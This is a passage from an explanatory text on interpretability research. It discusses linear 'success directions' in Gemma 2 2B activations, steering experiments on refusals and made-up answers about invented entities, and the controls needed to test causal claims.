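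Near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee control either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and labelled each question by whether the entity exists. Both δ and a logistic probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000. But adding δ to the activations reduced refusals, so the model made up more answers.

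This doesn't contradict EleutherAI's theorem, which is about reading the label linearly from the activations, not about how the model uses it. The model could represent more strongly that an entity is unfamiliar and still answer. δ may also have captured differences between the prompts, as Galeone and colleagues suspect.

A direction built from the model's output weights worked better. It favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and using it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps JSON (a data format) in code-block markers, a direction from the output weights predicted the behaviour and switched it off every time. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so.

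### Testing a causal claim about success

Held-out AUC is enough to justify using a success direction for routing or abstaining, even if the model doesn't use that direction or a steering experiment fails. To claim that the direction influences success, researchers have to change the activations and measure the model's answers on questions they didn't use for fitting.

The comparison needs many random directions. If none of 100 random directions has an effect as large as the fitted direction's, the p-value is about 1/101, or 0.01. Scaling the directions to have equal side effects is safer than giving them equal lengths, because vectors of the same length disrupt the model more in some directions than in others. Differences of means computed from shuffled labels are a useful second control because, like δ, they tend to lie along high-variance directions, which uniformly random directions mostly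 miss.

Steering experiments also need to count wrong answers that become right, right answers that become wrong, and new abstentions separately, for both the fitted direction and the controls, to show which of these the direction changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and steering turns 20 of its wrong answers into "I don't know". Its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 60% to 75%, but it answers no more questions correctly. An experiment that reports only this accuracy could mistake a direction that causes abstention for one that causes success.
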